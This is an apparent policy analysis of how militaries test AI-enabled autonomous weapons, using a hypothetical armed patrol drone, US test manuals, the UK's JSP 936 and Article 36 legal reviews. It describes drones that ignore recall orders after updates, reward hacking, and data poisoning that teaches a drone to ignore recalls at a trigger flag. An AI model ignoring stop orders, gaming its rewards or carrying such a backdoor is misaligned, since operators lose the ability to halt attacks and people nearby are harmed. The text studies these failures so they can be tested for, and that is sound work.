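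Leaving this decision to the owner is practical because it knows the weapon best, and three of the Pentagon's busiest officials can't examine every software patch. If they had to, safety fixes would be delayed along with every other update. But an owner can only compare the versions using what it knows. On paper, an armed drone with the new tracker has the same mission, waters and targets as before, and few people would call a better tracker a substantial difference. Nobody intended the effect on recalls, so it would not appear in a description of the update. An owner is much less likely to misjudge the change if it tests how the weapon responds to human control before deciding about the review.

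A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons has a similar weakness. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time when two services buy the same jammer, but a safety review is one of the main ways to find out whether a change has created new risk.

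The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing.

### Weapons by policy, and systems that are not weapons

A weapon can also become autonomous without any change to its software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can recognise and track targets and could plausibly count as autonomous, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on each attack. If a commander removed that step, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to do this without approval, but the rule works only if they recognise that the change makes the weapon autonomous.

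That line can be hard to draw, because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group". In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Testers would need an answer before they could pass or fail the drones on the second item, keeping to assigned targets.

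The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber tools, any system that is not a weapon, mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers to the target. The patrol drone in its original, unarmed form is therefore exempt from all the rules above. The directive would not require anyone to retest the drone's recall after an update, though other Pentagon test policies would still apply to it.

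The exclusion of systems that aren't weapons may be the most important one. AI agents can now sort incoming intelligence, draw up plans and propose attacks without controlling a weapon themselves, and according to Just Security it is unclear where they fit in the Pentagon's categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the software linking detection to attack should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The way systems respond to human control provides a good argument for this. In the first section's example, a planning program on shore cancelled the drone's recall by reissuing its unfinished patrol. A test of the drone alone would miss that fault, even if the drone were armed.

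### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Controllability means that people can observe a system's operation and results, and take "corrective action" when necessary. Steerability means that people can influence how a system behaves internally so that it works towards the objectives they set.

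Controllability comes close to the first and sixth items on the checklist, stopping and truthful reporting. But "corrective action" is a loose standard, which the navy would meet if a drone ignored its recall and the navy fixed the software the following week. Steerability is further from the checklist, because it concerns how well a system pursues the objectives it has. A drone that kept chasing its assigned boat through every distraction, including a recall, could score very well. Robustness can conflict with the checklist. The memorandum defines it as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, but under the third item, a system should ask for input or hand back control when it is outside those conditions. Testers would have to decide, for example, whether a drone in thick fog should keep performing its task or turn to its operator.

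The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Its main benefit for testing is that a supplier should no longer be able to change a model unannounced, so the government has a chance to order new tests. The memorandum does not require those tests or define a material change. A drawback of the rule is that a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault in its model can warn the government but can't switch the model off.

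By early October 2026, defence and intelligence leaders had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including methods for maintaining high-security systems over time. Some of these methods may be classified. If they cover retesting after an update, they could supply the detail the directive lacks.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The update is meant to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This wording is more likely aimed at companies that try to restrict how the military uses their products than at the machines themselves. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside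 regulators. If the wording did apply to machines, it would fill the gap on conflicting orders, because a chain of command settles whose order counts.

Former officials largely agreed about the order. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*) that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum and noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update.

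The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, with no public sign of a new version by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but the January 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems. The command is to begin work by October 2027 with some of the powers of a military service. The 2023 directive makes the services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for retesting weapons. An update would have to specify whether the new command retests its own drones.

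In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require weapons to have a means for operators to intervene or end an action, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. It would also require the Pentagon to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These provisions address stopping and reporting more directly than the directive does. The same article reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, who decides how much retesting a change needs. In mid-November the bill still had to pass Congress, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)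 called its future uncertain.

### When the machine starts the action

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The document is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it and NDTV carried the report. A chapter on the future says that humans currently initiate actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

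If the military does move that way, stopping becomes the most important behaviour to test. A lost message or a distracted operator usually means no attack when a person has to start each one, but it means the attack goes ahead when the machine starts it.

A small calculation shows the difference. Let $e$ be the chance that the computer picks a wrong target, $d$ the chance that the operator notices the mistake, and $s$ the chance that the weapon obeys a stop order in time. If the operator has to approve each attack, the chance of a wrong attack is

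$$e(1-d)$$

If the weapon attacks unless the operator stops it, the chance is

$$e(1-ds)$$

Suppose the computer is wrong 1% of the time and the operator notices nine in ten of its mistakes. If the operator must approve each attack, one attack in 1,000 is wrong. The rate is the same if the operator only monitors the weapon, as long as it always obeys an order to stop. If an update lowers $s$, the probability that it obeys, to 0.5, the rate under monitoring rises to 5.5 in 1,000, even though the computer and the operator are as good as before. This comparison favors monitoring because it assumes that people watch a screen as carefully as they check a request for approval.

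The weapon must also obey quickly enough to stop the attack. Suppose it can call off an attack up to ten seconds after choosing a target. If the operator needs four seconds to notice a mistake and three to decide, and the radio link takes one, the weapon has two seconds left to comply. If it takes three, it will hit the target despite having accepted the order. An authority test should therefore measure how long the weapon takes to comply, and testers should send some of the stop orders near the last possible moment.

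A fault in the stop order would also go unnoticed for longer than a fault in the approval command. A crew that has to approve every attack uses the approval command each time and would notice at once if it broke. Operators who only monitor the system send a stop order when something is already going wrong, which may be a few times a year. If an update broke the stop order, nobody would find out until they needed it, unless testers had sent one in the meantime.

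## The Pentagon's test manuals of 2024 and 2025: what testers are told to check

Testers' instructions largely determine whether they send a stop order after each update. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the Pentagon issued three documents on how to test AI and autonomous systems. They contain a good deal of guidance that would help a careful team find changes in how a system responds to human control, but the only binding document does not require the most revealing test, in which a system has to give up its mission to obey.

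### One binding manual and two guidebooks

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024 and is binding. It covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. For a system on the Pentagon's oversight list, the director of operational test and evaluation has to approve any departure from the manual. The manual is stricter about testing an AI model inside the whole system, where it lists what tests "must" include, than about testing the model on its own, where it lists what they "may" include.

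The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It would cover the patrol drone's tracker if engineers trained it on labelled pictures of boats. It would not cover the drone's steering if they trained that by rewarding successful chases, although steering trained this way is more likely to learn that a recall means losing a reward. The department plans to extend the manual once test methods mature. The delay is defensible, since a binding procedure that doesn't work would give false assurance, but armed forces are going ahead with these kinds of AI in the meantime.

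The other two documents advise government teams on testing during development. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (the AI guidebook), published in February 2025, lists automated defensive weapons among the existing uses of reinforcement learning. It also summarises test frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which cover the model, its users, its integration with other components, and its performance in realistic missions.

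The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), or autonomy guidebook, followed in September and states that it "is not a directive". It warns that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. It covers military machines that act physically without continuous human control, but not decision aids that do not act physically or AI that works outside the autonomous system. The planning program on shore that cancelled the drone's recall would probably fall outside this scope, although the drone's interaction with that program would not.

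### The test strategy

Suppose the navy is about to test its armed patrol drone. The programme first writes a test strategy. Under the manual, the strategy must set out the measures testers will use and how they will evaluate the drone and its operators as a team. It must also identify which results testers will need to recheck as the drone and its enemies change, and include a plan for spotting changes in design or environment that may require more tests.

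Poorly chosen performance measures can make a system less obedient. The AI guidebook gives the example of a chemical detector whose maker earns more when it catches attacks. Training will then penalise missed attacks heavily, which tends to cause more false alarms, possibly until the detector is useless. Similarly, if the drone contractor's bonus depends on interceptions, training could penalise the drone for abandoning a chase, even when it does so to obey a recall.

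The guidebook advises testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximise and to alert the programme manager if it doesn't match the mission. It also advises them to look for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. It compares this to an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. None of this advice mentions obedience, but a tester could apply it unchanged when checking whether a system obeys a recall order.

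### Operating conditions

Testers must next define the conditions in which the drone will work and collect evidence across all of them. They can't try every combination, so the manual lists several methods for choosing which to test, including combinatorial testing, which systematically covers the interactions between conditions.

Suppose testers vary four things when they recall the drone: its state (patrol, track or engage), the size of the boat (small, medium or large), the sea (calm, choppy or rough) and the light (day, dusk or night). There are $3^4 = 81$ combinations. Nine well-chosen trials are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, so they will expose any fault that depends on only two. The original drone ignored recalls when it was tracking a large boat on a calm sea, so its fault depended on three. Nine trials would probably miss it, because they include only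 nine of the 27 possible combinations of state, boat and sea. A set of 27 trials can include every combination of any three conditions, and would find the fault if the drone fails every time those conditions occur.

Those 27 trials would have found a fault that the navy's 300 recalls missed, but only if somebody had thought to vary the size of the boat. The AI guidebook says testers may struggle to identify which conditions affect an opaque model, and suggests asking subject experts. Testers also still need many repeated trials to estimate how often the drone fails for other reasons. By the rule of three, 27 trials without a failure only put an upper bound of roughly 11% on the failure rate.

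The manual also includes differential testing, in which testers run similar versions of a system on the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. This suits updates well because testers can put the old and updated drones through the same chase, send both the same recall, and see whether only one turns back. They don't have to know in advance what the update might have broken, but the test can only reveal a changed response to recall if it includes one.

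### Data and model checks

The manual divides a model's data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it with the second, and share the third with the testers. They never see the fourth, the independent test set, so they can't tune the model to the test. This set must not overlap with the others, and it must include conditions missing from the training data.

The main measures at this stage are accuracy, precision and recall (the statistical measure, not an order for the drone to return). Suppose the drone examines 200 boats, 50 of which belong to smugglers. It flags 60 boats, including 40 that belong to smugglers.

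- Precision is the share of flagged boats that are smugglers' boats: $40/60$, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of smugglers' boats that the drone flagged: $40/50$, or 80%.
- Accuracy is the share of all boats that it classified correctly. It was right about 40 smugglers' boats and 130 innocent ones, so accuracy is $170/200$, or 85%.

The manual uses "recall" only in this statistical sense. A tracker could score 100% on all three measures while its drone ignores every order to come home, because the boat pictures used to test the tracker contain no orders. In the software update example, the tracker's improvement stopped the recall orders from getting through, so these measures would have risen as control behaviour got worse.

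The AI guidebook covers how models fail in more detail. Testers usually try a system under a few conditions and assume that it behaves similarly in between. A machine-learning model may not, because a small change in its input can produce a very different output. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, it suggests searching for failures, using each result to choose the next trial.

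It also describes metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody can specify the correct output exactly. Testers change the input in a way that should have a known effect, or none, and check what happens. For example, they may not know the best route home for the drone, but they know that replacing a small boat with a ferry should not affect whether the drone comes home.

Another recommendation might have exposed the fault before the navy accepted the drone. The guidebook warns that a model can pass a small number of tests by luck, and advises developers to fit instruments that record how it reaches its decisions. All 300 of the navy's recalls succeeded, but only because the old tracker kept losing small boats. A log of the drone's decisions would have shown that each recall took effect only after the tracker lost its target, and a tester who read it would have known that fixing this weakness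 would make recalls fail.

### Simulation

For trials that are too dangerous or too numerous to fly, the manual provides for combinations of real machines, people in simulators and simulated forces. Testers are to use these to explore how the system fails, and must track which hardware and software versions they used. If a drone has changed since a simulated recall, the result may not show how the current version would respond.

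According to the AI guidebook, the most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time, on realistic sensor inputs. Other simulations risk missing important failures, and timing errors can produce behaviour that the real system would not show. A timing error could completely hide the drone's fault. If the simulated tracker loses its target every few seconds and the real one does not, the simulated drone will obey thousands of recalls in a row. The rule of three would then give a very low bound on the simulated drone's failure rate, but that bound would not apply to the real drone.

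The guidebook tells testers to check simulations against live trials, but it says live data will probably cover only a small part of the conditions that matter. It quotes an earlier Defense Science Board study, which recommended simulating thousands of cases and then testing the extreme ones on the real system. For the drone, that would mean flying the real aircraft through the chases in which recall took longest to work in simulation.

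### Live trials with users

When the drone flies with real operators, the manual requires testers to measure how often it performs its tasks correctly, how often it performs unintended tasks, and how quickly it responds to its users. They must also assess how well users can predict what it will do, including when it leaves its expected limits. Finally, they must assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, which Patriot crews had little training to do in 2003.

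Two of these measures can miss an ignored recall. The drone's assigned task is to chase boats, so a tester might not count a continued chase as an unintended task. Response time is a better measure, but an average can hide the cases that matter. Suppose the drone obeys 290 recalls within a second while it is searching, and takes a minute to obey each of ten recalls during a chase. Its average response time is

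$$\frac{290 \times 1 + 10 \times 60}{300} \approx 3 \text{ seconds}$$

which looks fine in a report. The manual does not require testers to break the figure down by operating state. A team that followed the AI guidebook's advice on worst cases would notice the ten slow recalls.

According to the guidebook's summary, the CDAO advises testers to use representative service members instead of engineers or hand-picked crews, and to measure whether operators' trust in the system matches its performance. Testers should also check the accuracy of the system's information, which is relevant to whether it reports truthfully. To find emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which arises from interactions within or between systems, the CDAO recommends free play, in which participants don't have to follow a script. Hawley's account of Patriot supports this, because Patriot's mistakes in later tests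 appeared mostly when a test departed from its script. The CDAO adds that there is no ready-made way to measure emergence.

The guidebook says that people and machines increasingly pass responsibility back and forth, and that when and how they do so affects how well they work together. It advises testers to assess this as well as the outcome of the mission. But it calls the available measures immature and doesn't specify when a system should ask for help, so the navy would have to decide for itself how thick the fog must be before the drone hands control back.

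The strongest advice on stopping a system concerns the readiness review before operational testing. The guidebook tells programmes to expect safety authorities to want evidence that operators can "identify and promptly stop unintended or detrimental behavior". A live demonstration would be the obvious way to provide it.

### Cyber tests

The manual requires live-fire testing to include attacks on the AI itself. Testers must try data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train or test a model. They must also try evasion, in which an attacker fools a working system, for instance by painting a smuggler's boat to look like a buoy. The other required attacks are interrogation and extraction, in which an attacker questions a system or draws sensitive information out of it.

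Poisoning is the most relevant of these to how the drone responds to human control. An attacker could add training examples that teach the drone to ignore recalls whenever it sees a particular flag. Ordinary recall trials would almost certainly miss this, because no tester would think to fly that flag. The manual requires testers to attack the training data, which at least makes them consider the possibility, but it does not require them to check whether the drone still obeys afterwards.

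The manual also requires testers to evaluate security, which it defines to include resistance to unauthorised acts, and to follow the Pentagon's general rules on surviving attack. A competent team would therefore try to send the drone a false command, even though forged orders are not on the list. Neither the manual nor the AI guidebook's list of test questions addresses two genuine commands that conflict.

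### After fielding

The manual is most useful on changes to the system. The programme manager must write down criteria for new tests after fielding. Test plans must state when, how and how often engineers train the drone's models, including any training during the tests, and identify the regression tests that each round of training requires. Training mid-test can weaken the evidence considerably. If engineers retrained the drone after the first 150 of its 300 recalls, only the last 150 would test the version the navy is buying, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2% instead of 1%.

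Test organisations must also help monitor fielded systems. The manual's examples are automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if something goes wrong. Returning to the earlier version would restore the drone's recall in the waters where the navy mostly uses it.

The weakness is that each programme chooses what triggers a retest. If the navy decides to retest whenever the drone detects fewer than 90% of boats, the tracker update will not trigger a retest, because it improves detection. A rule requiring a short set of recall tests for every new version would catch the fault, but the manual does not require one.

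Learning in service raises a similar problem. Testers must characterise how behaviour emerges as a system learns, and must make it possible to detect "data drift", a change in the inputs that the system receives. A check for data drift would miss the problem if the drone became slower to abandon a chase when recalled, while still seeing the same boats in the same weather. The AI guidebook also recommends monitoring performance, with thresholds that trigger intervention. That would help if the performance measures included recall time, but a drone that gives up fewer chases may appear to be improving.

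The guidebook also recommends releasing systems in phases and keeping the test teams and equipment that a programme would normally give up after fielding. Cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office will make this hard to do.

### The checklist against the documents

In the table, "required" means the manual requires testers to examine the item, at least in general terms, and "suggested" means the AI guidebook recommends it. "Absent" means the manual doesn't tell testers to examine the item, or the AI guidebook's list of test questions leaves it out. The autonomy guidebook requires nothing, so the last column gives the chapter a tester would turn to first.

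| Item | Manual 5000.101 | AI guidebook | Closest chapter in the autonomy guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stops when told (recall, override) | Required: evaluate whether the system is "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves | Suggested: "assess means to disengage or deactivate systems when necessary" | Runtime assurance |
| 2. Keeps to its area, time, targets and tools | Required: measure "how often the system performed unintended tasks" | Suggested: assess whether its actions match the operator's intent | Autonomy requirements and specifications |
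| 3. Asks for input or hands back control | Absent; the nearest passage concerns users' ability to predict a system outside its expected limits | Suggested: assess how people and machines transfer "responsibility and control" | Human-autonomy team performance |
| 4. Obeys only authorised people | Required: evaluate security. Absent: conflicting orders | Suggested: test security. Absent: conflicting orders | Exploitable vulnerabilities |
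| 5. Follows its lost-link orders | Absent; the nearest passage concerns simulating "degraded states" | Absent; a passage on teamwork mentions "degraded communications" | Failure path testing |
| 6. Reports truthfully | Absent; testers evaluate interfaces but need not compare them with what the system does | Suggested: check the accuracy of the information that users receive | Cognitive instrumentation |
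| Emergent behaviour | Required: "characterization of emergent behavior" | Suggested: run free-play trials and follow up what they find | Automated outlier search and boundary testing |
| Learning in service | Required: state when and how often models are trained, and identify the regression tests | Suggested: make regression tests cover the worst case as well as the average | Dynamic learning |
| Triggers for retesting | Required: write criteria, which the programme chooses | Suggested: set performance thresholds | Post-acceptance testing |
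| Obeys at the cost of the mission | Absent | Absent | None by title |

A team that did everything in the manual could still fail to discover that the updated drone ignores recalls. The team would have a plan for retesting, a record of what engineers had changed, and a requirement to identify regression tests. But regression tests repeat earlier tests, and the manual contains no instruction to recall the drone in each operating state. If the team had already recalled the drone from small boats, it would probably repeat those trials and catch the fault. It could miss the fault if it had tested only an emergency stop at the start of each flight.

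The passages about stopping a system assume that something has gone wrong with it. The manual defines a governable system as one that people can disengage or deactivate when it shows "unintended behavior", and the AI guidebook's advice on readiness likewise concerns unintended or harmful behaviour. But commanders also recall systems that are working correctly. A ceasefire may begin while a drone is closing on a legitimate target, or headquarters may learn that the target boat carries an informant. A recall order conflicts most with a drone's training when the drone is succeeding at the task it was trained to complete. No passage in the manual calls for testing this case, and the AI guidebook's questions don't cover it.

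No manual can list every trial, and many testers would try to stop a weapon in the middle of an attack without being told to. But the Pentagon wrote binding instructions for AI partly because testers' habits come from older machines, which gave them little reason to suspect that whether the off switch worked depended on how well the mission was going.

The autonomy guidebook has chapters on two methods that could fill part of the gap. System-theoretic process analysis, from safety engineering, starts with a map of who controls what. Analysts then ask how each command could lead to harm, for example by failing to arrive or by arriving too late. For the drone, analysts would examine the recall command before anyone designed a trial. Code isolation keeps critical software separate from the rest, so the navy could update the tracker without changing the code that handles recalls. This would help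 only if engineers also stopped the recall code from waiting for the tracker.

### The testers' account and the outside view

Testers traditionally fixed a design, tried it at selected points and judged the whole design from those results. The AI guidebook argues that this is no longer enough. Engineers know that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test it carefully there, but no comparable theory predicts where a neural network's behaviour will do so. A tiny change in input may cause an abrupt change in behaviour, and because networks are regularly retrained, the version tested may not stay in service for long.

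The office that oversees developmental testing therefore wants it to become a continuum, in which testers join a programme at the earliest design stage, use each result to plan the next trial, and keep testing after the system is fielded. For a system that changes every month, this is better than one large test before a deadline, the approach Hawley criticised in the case of Patriot. The guidebook predicts higher costs and longer schedules.

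The main outside assessment, the CNAS report *Safe and Effective*, put more weight on what testers measure and called for metrics for the Pentagon's ethical principles. The testers' own AI guidebook likewise says that "quantifiable metrics are not well established" for principles such as "governable". In September 2025, the autonomy guidebook still listed subjective, untestable or poorly defined requirements among the main difficulties of testing.

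The AI guidebook also partly addresses the CNAS warning about groups of autonomous systems by advising testers to integrate components a few at a time, test after each step, and seek assurance that the system's interactions with others cause no harm. If testers connected the drone to the planning program on shore and then recalled the drone, they would see the program cancel the recall.

For control behaviour, the CNAS recommendation on metrics is the more urgent of the two reforms. Even a single test before fielding could reveal that a drone ignores recalls if the test had the right pass mark, but more frequent testing will not reveal this if no test includes a recall. A simple metric for "governable" would be enough. For each software version and operating state, the navy could report how many recalls its testers sent, what share the drone obeyed within five seconds, and how long the slowest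 response took.

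## British rules and international legal reviews: when does a changed system count as new?

The American test manuals let each programme choose which changes trigger new tests. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, instead requires teams to retest AI whenever they update it. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the tools that teams need to follow it were still in development.

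JSP 936 covers more kinds of AI than the binding American manual, including planning software and reinforcement learning in autonomous systems. It would therefore apply to a drone that had learned to steer by being rewarded for successful chases, and to the program on shore that kept cancelling the drone's recall.

### Who accepts the risk

Each system has a risk owner, who must judge throughout its life whether the evidence justifies users' reliance on it. Before anyone reuses a retrained model, the risk owner must have enough information to understand the risk, which should include the model's known errors and weaknesses. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects are properly checked. All had done so by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When a system passes from its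 developers to the forces, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

Teams rate each use of AI by how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation that runs the project. Major risks go to a department-wide committee, and critical ones to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

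The rating depends on the risk that remains when all safeguards are working as intended. This is a problem for control behaviour because recall is itself a safeguard. Suppose a team would rate the armed patrol drone "major" without a working recall and "moderate" with one. The recall works, so the team rates the drone "moderate", and nobody outside the navy has to approve it. If an update then breaks the recall, the rating is wrong but stays the same until somebody notices. Teams must reassess the risk when "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest that it has changed, but most people would not see a better tracker as that kind of change.

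Once somebody notices that a system in service is behaving outside acceptable bounds, the forces must take it out of use until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

### A safety case and a list of passed tests

For systems that could hurt people, JSP 936 requires teams to analyse the new risks that AI brings and include them in the safety case. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in stated conditions. JSP 936 leaves its detailed contents to a separate defence standard. For the patrol drone, part of the argument might run like this:

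1. The drone is safe to patrol among fishing boats, because an operator can call it off before it harms anyone.
2. The operator can do this because the drone acts on a recall within five seconds, whatever it is doing.
3. The evidence for step 2 is 300 successful recalls and an engineer's study of the code that handles orders.

A list of passed tests would contain only the 300 recalls. Comparing them with step 2 reveals gaps, such as too few recalls during a chase. An engineer who studied the code to support step 2 would also find that recall depends on the tracker.

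The argument is useful again after an update. If the engineer has written it down, they can see that a new tracker means step 2 has to be checked again. A list of 300 passed tests doesn't show which results a new tracker could affect.

The people who write safety cases usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that supports each step and stop when they have some. A long document full of weak steps can then be more misleading than a short list of tests run honestly, so somebody independent needs to challenge the argument. JSP 936 partly meets this need by requiring separate data, used by a separate team, for checking a model.

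It also requires several kinds of evidence that a safety case could use. Teams must show that the AI works throughout its approved operating conditions, including at their edges, and behaves safely outside them. They must analyse the hazards that using AI introduces. They must also work out which tasks people do and which the machine does in every mode, so that people stay in control of the system's effects.

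When AI replaces an older method, a team may be permitted to argue that the AI performs at least as well overall, but this argument could hide a loss of control. Suppose the old drone hits six fishing boats a year and responds to every recall, while the new one hits two boats and fails to respond to three recalls. Total failures fall from six to five. A safety case with a separate claim about recall would not allow the drop in boats hit to offset the failed recalls.

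### Human control, retraining and learning in service

The ministry's policy is based on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through involvement suited to the context. For each context of use, a team must set out where people are involved and who is responsible. If the context changes, the team must re-examine how people control the system. A software update that does not change the drone's mission or the waters it operates in would not trigger this rule. JSP 936 also does not specifically require a test that a system obeys an order to stop.

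The rule on updates comes closer to requiring tests of how a system responds to human control. After an update, such as retraining on new data, teams must test both new and existing behaviours, partly because a model can lose an old skill while learning a new one (catastrophic forgetting). Users must also take part in testing after retraining, which helps because an operator is likely to try the recall button.

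A team could follow this rule and still miss the drone's fault. The tracker is AI, but the code that reads recall orders is ordinary software. If the team takes "existing behaviours" to mean what the tracker did before, it will check that the drone can still follow large boats but won't test a recall order. If it takes the phrase to mean what the whole drone did before, it will test recall too.

JSP 936 does not ban systems that learn in service. Where engineers intend an AI to change, there must be procedures to keep its behaviour acceptable. The policy recommends planning how to control online learning but does not require it. Teams must monitor performance at an "appropriate rate", which they choose. As with the American guidance, they would notice recalls gradually slowing only if they chose to time them.

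### What a legal review asks

A weapon can work as its designers intended and still be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, therefore requires states that have joined the Protocol to conduct legal reviews of new weapons. *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* (Buchan, 2026) examines whether this duty is also part of customary law, which can bind states that have not joined. Governments organise their reviews differently. SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, described the procedures of nine countries, including Britain and the United States.

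The reviewers have to determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), they should consider both the weapon itself and how forces will use it, including their tactics and rules of engagement. States must also review weapons they buy off the shelf.

To answer the question, reviewers must be able to foresee the weapon's effects in the circumstances where forces expect to use it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains that machine learning makes this harder, because its performance can be unreliable and difficult to evaluate. If the armed drone were meant to hunt enemy missile boats in wartime, reviewers would need to know how often it mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat in different seas and at different times of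 day.

They would also need to know how reliably it responds to a recall. The law of war requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. A crew can't do that if its drone doesn't respond to recalls, so recall data belongs in a legal review as much as data on recognising targets.

There is little sign that states keep reviewing a weapon once it is in service. The ICRC has recommended that they repeat a review when new evidence emerges. But Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the treaty article, found no evidence that states did so, and little evidence that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service.

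### When the weapon keeps changing

Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* explains that, for most of the history of weapons reviews, lawyers reviewed a weapon again only after a significant modification. It is much harder to tell when a review is out of date if the weapon's software changes every month or learns while in use.

One answer is that any change in how a weapon chooses its targets calls for a new review. The reviewers approved the weapon because they could predict what it would attack. If engineers retrain the part that chooses targets, that prediction may no longer hold, because the evidence for it came from a different version. This rule is also easy to apply, since nobody has to argue about whether a change is big enough.

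Reviewing each update takes time. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The other side needs a software update within hours, and the enemy will then try something else. If each update has to wait weeks for lawyers, the army must either fight with software that can't recognise the tanks or skip the review.

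The other answer is to review the limits of change in advance. Lawyers might approve a weapon that recognises tanks and allow engineers to retrain it on new disguises, provided that it still attacks only tanks, stays within its area and mistakes no more than one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank. An update within those limits would need tests but no new review. This rule seems more workable for weapons that face an enemy who adapts quickly.

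A rule for when a changed system counts as new depends on well-chosen limits. Suppose the rule allows each update to lower the share of recalls that a weapon obeys by up to two percentage points from the previous version. After twelve monthly updates, the share could fall from 99% to 75% without any update breaking the rule. Lawyers can prevent this by comparing every version with the one they originally approved. Each comparison also needs enough trials. By the rule of three, testers need about 300 recalls without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the weapon obeys at least 99% of recalls.

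### An update that changes only the recall

Suppose an enemy has been sending forged recall orders to an armed drone. The manufacturer responds with an update that makes the drone wait for two copies of a recall order before it turns back. The update changes nothing else, so the drone finds, chooses and attacks targets exactly as before.

The operator's console sends a copy every second, and the drone has five seconds to obey. If each copy has a chance $q$ of getting through, the old version obeys in time with probability

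$$1-(1-q)^5$$

The new version needs at least two copies, so its probability is

$$1-(1-q)^5-5q(1-q)^4$$

Over a clear radio link, with $q = 0.95$, both versions obey more than 99.99% of recalls. Testers who sent 300 recalls over such a link would almost certainly see no failures. Under jamming, with $q = 0.3$, the old version obeys 83% of recalls in time and the new one 47%.

The first rule would not catch this, because the update does not affect how the drone chooses targets. The second would catch it only if the lawyers had set a limit on recall. If all their limits concern targets, areas and mistaken identity, the update breaks none of them.

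A broader rule would treat a system as new if an update changes the weapon's expected effects. Suppose the drone starts 1,000 attacks under jamming and operators try to call off 20. With the old software, about three of those 20 go ahead anyway, and with the new software, about eleven do. An official might consider eight extra attacks in 1,000 insignificant, even though operators had decided to stop all eight, in some cases because the target was a fishing boat.

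A safety case is more likely to reveal the problem, because it includes the claim that the drone acts on a recall within five seconds, and the update changes the code that claim depends on. Lawyers could get the same protection by making the claim a condition of their approval and specifying in that condition the worst radio link they expect.

### The draft text in Geneva

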